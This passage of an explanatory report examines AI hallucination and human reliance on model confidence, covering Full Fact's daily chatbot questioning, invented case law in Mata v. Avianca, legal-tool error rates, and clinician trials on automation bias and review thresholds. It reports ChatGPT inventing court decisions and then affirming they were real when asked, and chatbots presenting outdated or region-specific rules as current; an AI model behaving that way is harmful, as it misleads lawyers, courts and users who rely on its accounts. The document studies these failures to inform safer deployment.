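The benchmark doesn't record the models' confidence, but in a side experiment with 350 short questions, the models abstained more often when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues think that obscure items appear in the training data just enough to prompt a guess. If so, a test built on invented items will overstate how cautious a model is about real but obscure subjects, such as a rare disease or a minor court ruling.

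### The same question on another day

Facts and models both change, so an answer that was right during testing may be wrong later. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the repeated answers to 22 of those questions by hand, on subjects from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

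Many answers were accurate and stayed accurate. Answers were outright inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. More often, the chatbots presented an outdated figure or policy as current. They also stated a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations.

A risk score can miss errors of that last kind, because a model can be rightly confident about a rule that holds in England but wrong to apply it to someone in Scotland. The user can ask a more precise question, or the model can ask where the user lives. Full Fact chose its 22 questions for their public importance, and they are too few to estimate an error rate. But a hospital or law firm could notice when a service changes by asking it a fixed set of questions every day.

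### Invented cases in court

The best-documented failures in real use come from courts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, which is roughly how a crude self-check works, and it had answered that they were. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

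Many similar cases followed. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions involving material invented by AI tools, and it had passed 500 entries before the end of 2025.

Such records show that these failures happen, get past trained professionals and have consequences. But they can't show how often the failures happen, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with a language model. Five hundred cases would be 5% of 10,000 such filings and 0.05% of a million. The database also omits failures that no opponent or judge noticed, and a case that doesn't exist is much easier to notice than a real case that a brief misdescribes. A rising count could result from worse tools, more users or more careful judges.

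Court records can't give a hallucination rate because they don't show how many questions were asked in total. For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put a known set of questions to commercial legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Most of the legal part of HalluHard also comes from this set. The tools have changed since, and the researchers chose some questions to be difficult, so the range isn't an estimate for everyday legal work either.

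### What people make of a model's confidence

The lawyers in New York had no risk score, and whether one would have helped depends on how people use such information. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. Participants saw multiple-choice and short-answer questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

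People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Their judgments also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people overestimated accuracy less and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

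Small differences in how a system words its uncertainty can affect how much people rely on its answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. Answers that opened with first-person wording such as "I'm not sure, but" made people agree with the system less often and get more questions right, though they still followed some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

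Knowing when to trust a model doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict a person's income with the help of a model. Showing the model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it, but didn't make their final predictions more accurate. A warning that an answer is doubtful is useful only to someone who can do better than the model on that question, as a pharmacist with a reference book often can but a patient at home often can't.

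People may even make better decisions when a model's stated confidence is distorted. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) first modelled how people respond to advice and then adjusted the confidence shown with it. Presenting the AI as more confident than it was improved people's final answers, because they had been giving good advice too little weight. An exaggerated number might improve a hospital's average decision, but it is no longer a probability, so the hospital can't use it to set a release threshold or check it against outcomes.

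### Trials with clinicians

Medical training doesn't remove these problems. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases either with GPT-4 and their usual resources or with the usual resources alone. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference of 2 points (interval −4 to 8), even though GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians weren't shown a calibrated risk score, so we don't know from this trial whether one would have brought their scores up to GPT-4's.

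In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing trouble. For some patients, they also saw a model's numerical score for each disease.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
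| Standard model's scores | +2.9 points |
| Standard model's scores with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model's scores | −11.3 points |
| Biased model's scores with explanations | −9.1 points |

The researchers built the biased model to make systematic mistakes, such as diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its harm was several times as large as the standard model's benefit. The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind the score. They could have revealed the bias, but they made no statistically significant difference.

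*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that specialists were also swayed by wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had supplied a wrong category for 12 of the 40 test images. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

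This matters for every abstention rule that passes doubtful questions to a person. The calculations behind such rules usually assume that the person will answer about as well as a specialist working alone. If the specialist sees the model's doubtful answer first, that assumption may fail when the answer is wrong. A simple safeguard would be to withhold the model's answer until the specialist has recorded a first judgment, though this takes more of the specialist's time.

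Clinicians can also give a model too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists the probabilities that a model had assigned to findings on chest X-rays. The model was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. They gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment, and they treated the two as independent even though both came from the same image. The researchers found that, under these conditions, it was usually better to give a case to either the model or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist assisted by the model.

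### When too many cases need review

Reviewers have limited attention, and the choice of threshold determines how many cases they must check. Hospitals have had this problem with older software. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Some of those overrides were correct, since many alerts were irrelevant to the patient, but clinicians who dismiss alerts out of habit also dismiss important ones.

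A predictive score can add to clinicians' workload while missing most cases. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The system's AUROC was 0.63. At the threshold they examined, it raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis.

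Applying a stricter review threshold to the same confidence score can leave more errors uncorrected, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A strict threshold sends 300 answers to reviewers, including 80 of the wrong ones. A looser threshold sends 100, including 50 of the wrong ones. Suppose also that reviewers correct 90% of the errors they see when they have 100 cases, but only half when they have 300, because they hurry. The strict threshold then leaves 60 errors uncorrected, and the looser one leaves 55.

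| Threshold | Cases to review | Errors released unreviewed | Errors reviewers miss | Wrong answers in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, with unhurried reviewers | 300 | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Strict, with hurried reviewers | 300 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Looser, with unhurried reviewers | 100 | 50 | 5 | 55 |

The strict threshold is much safer if the hospital has enough staff, but otherwise it triples the work and lets slightly more errors through. Selective risk is the same in the first two rows, at 20 wrong answers out of 700 released, so testing only the model and its risk score would not reveal the difference. Finding it requires a trial with the reviewers who will do the work, at their expected caseload.
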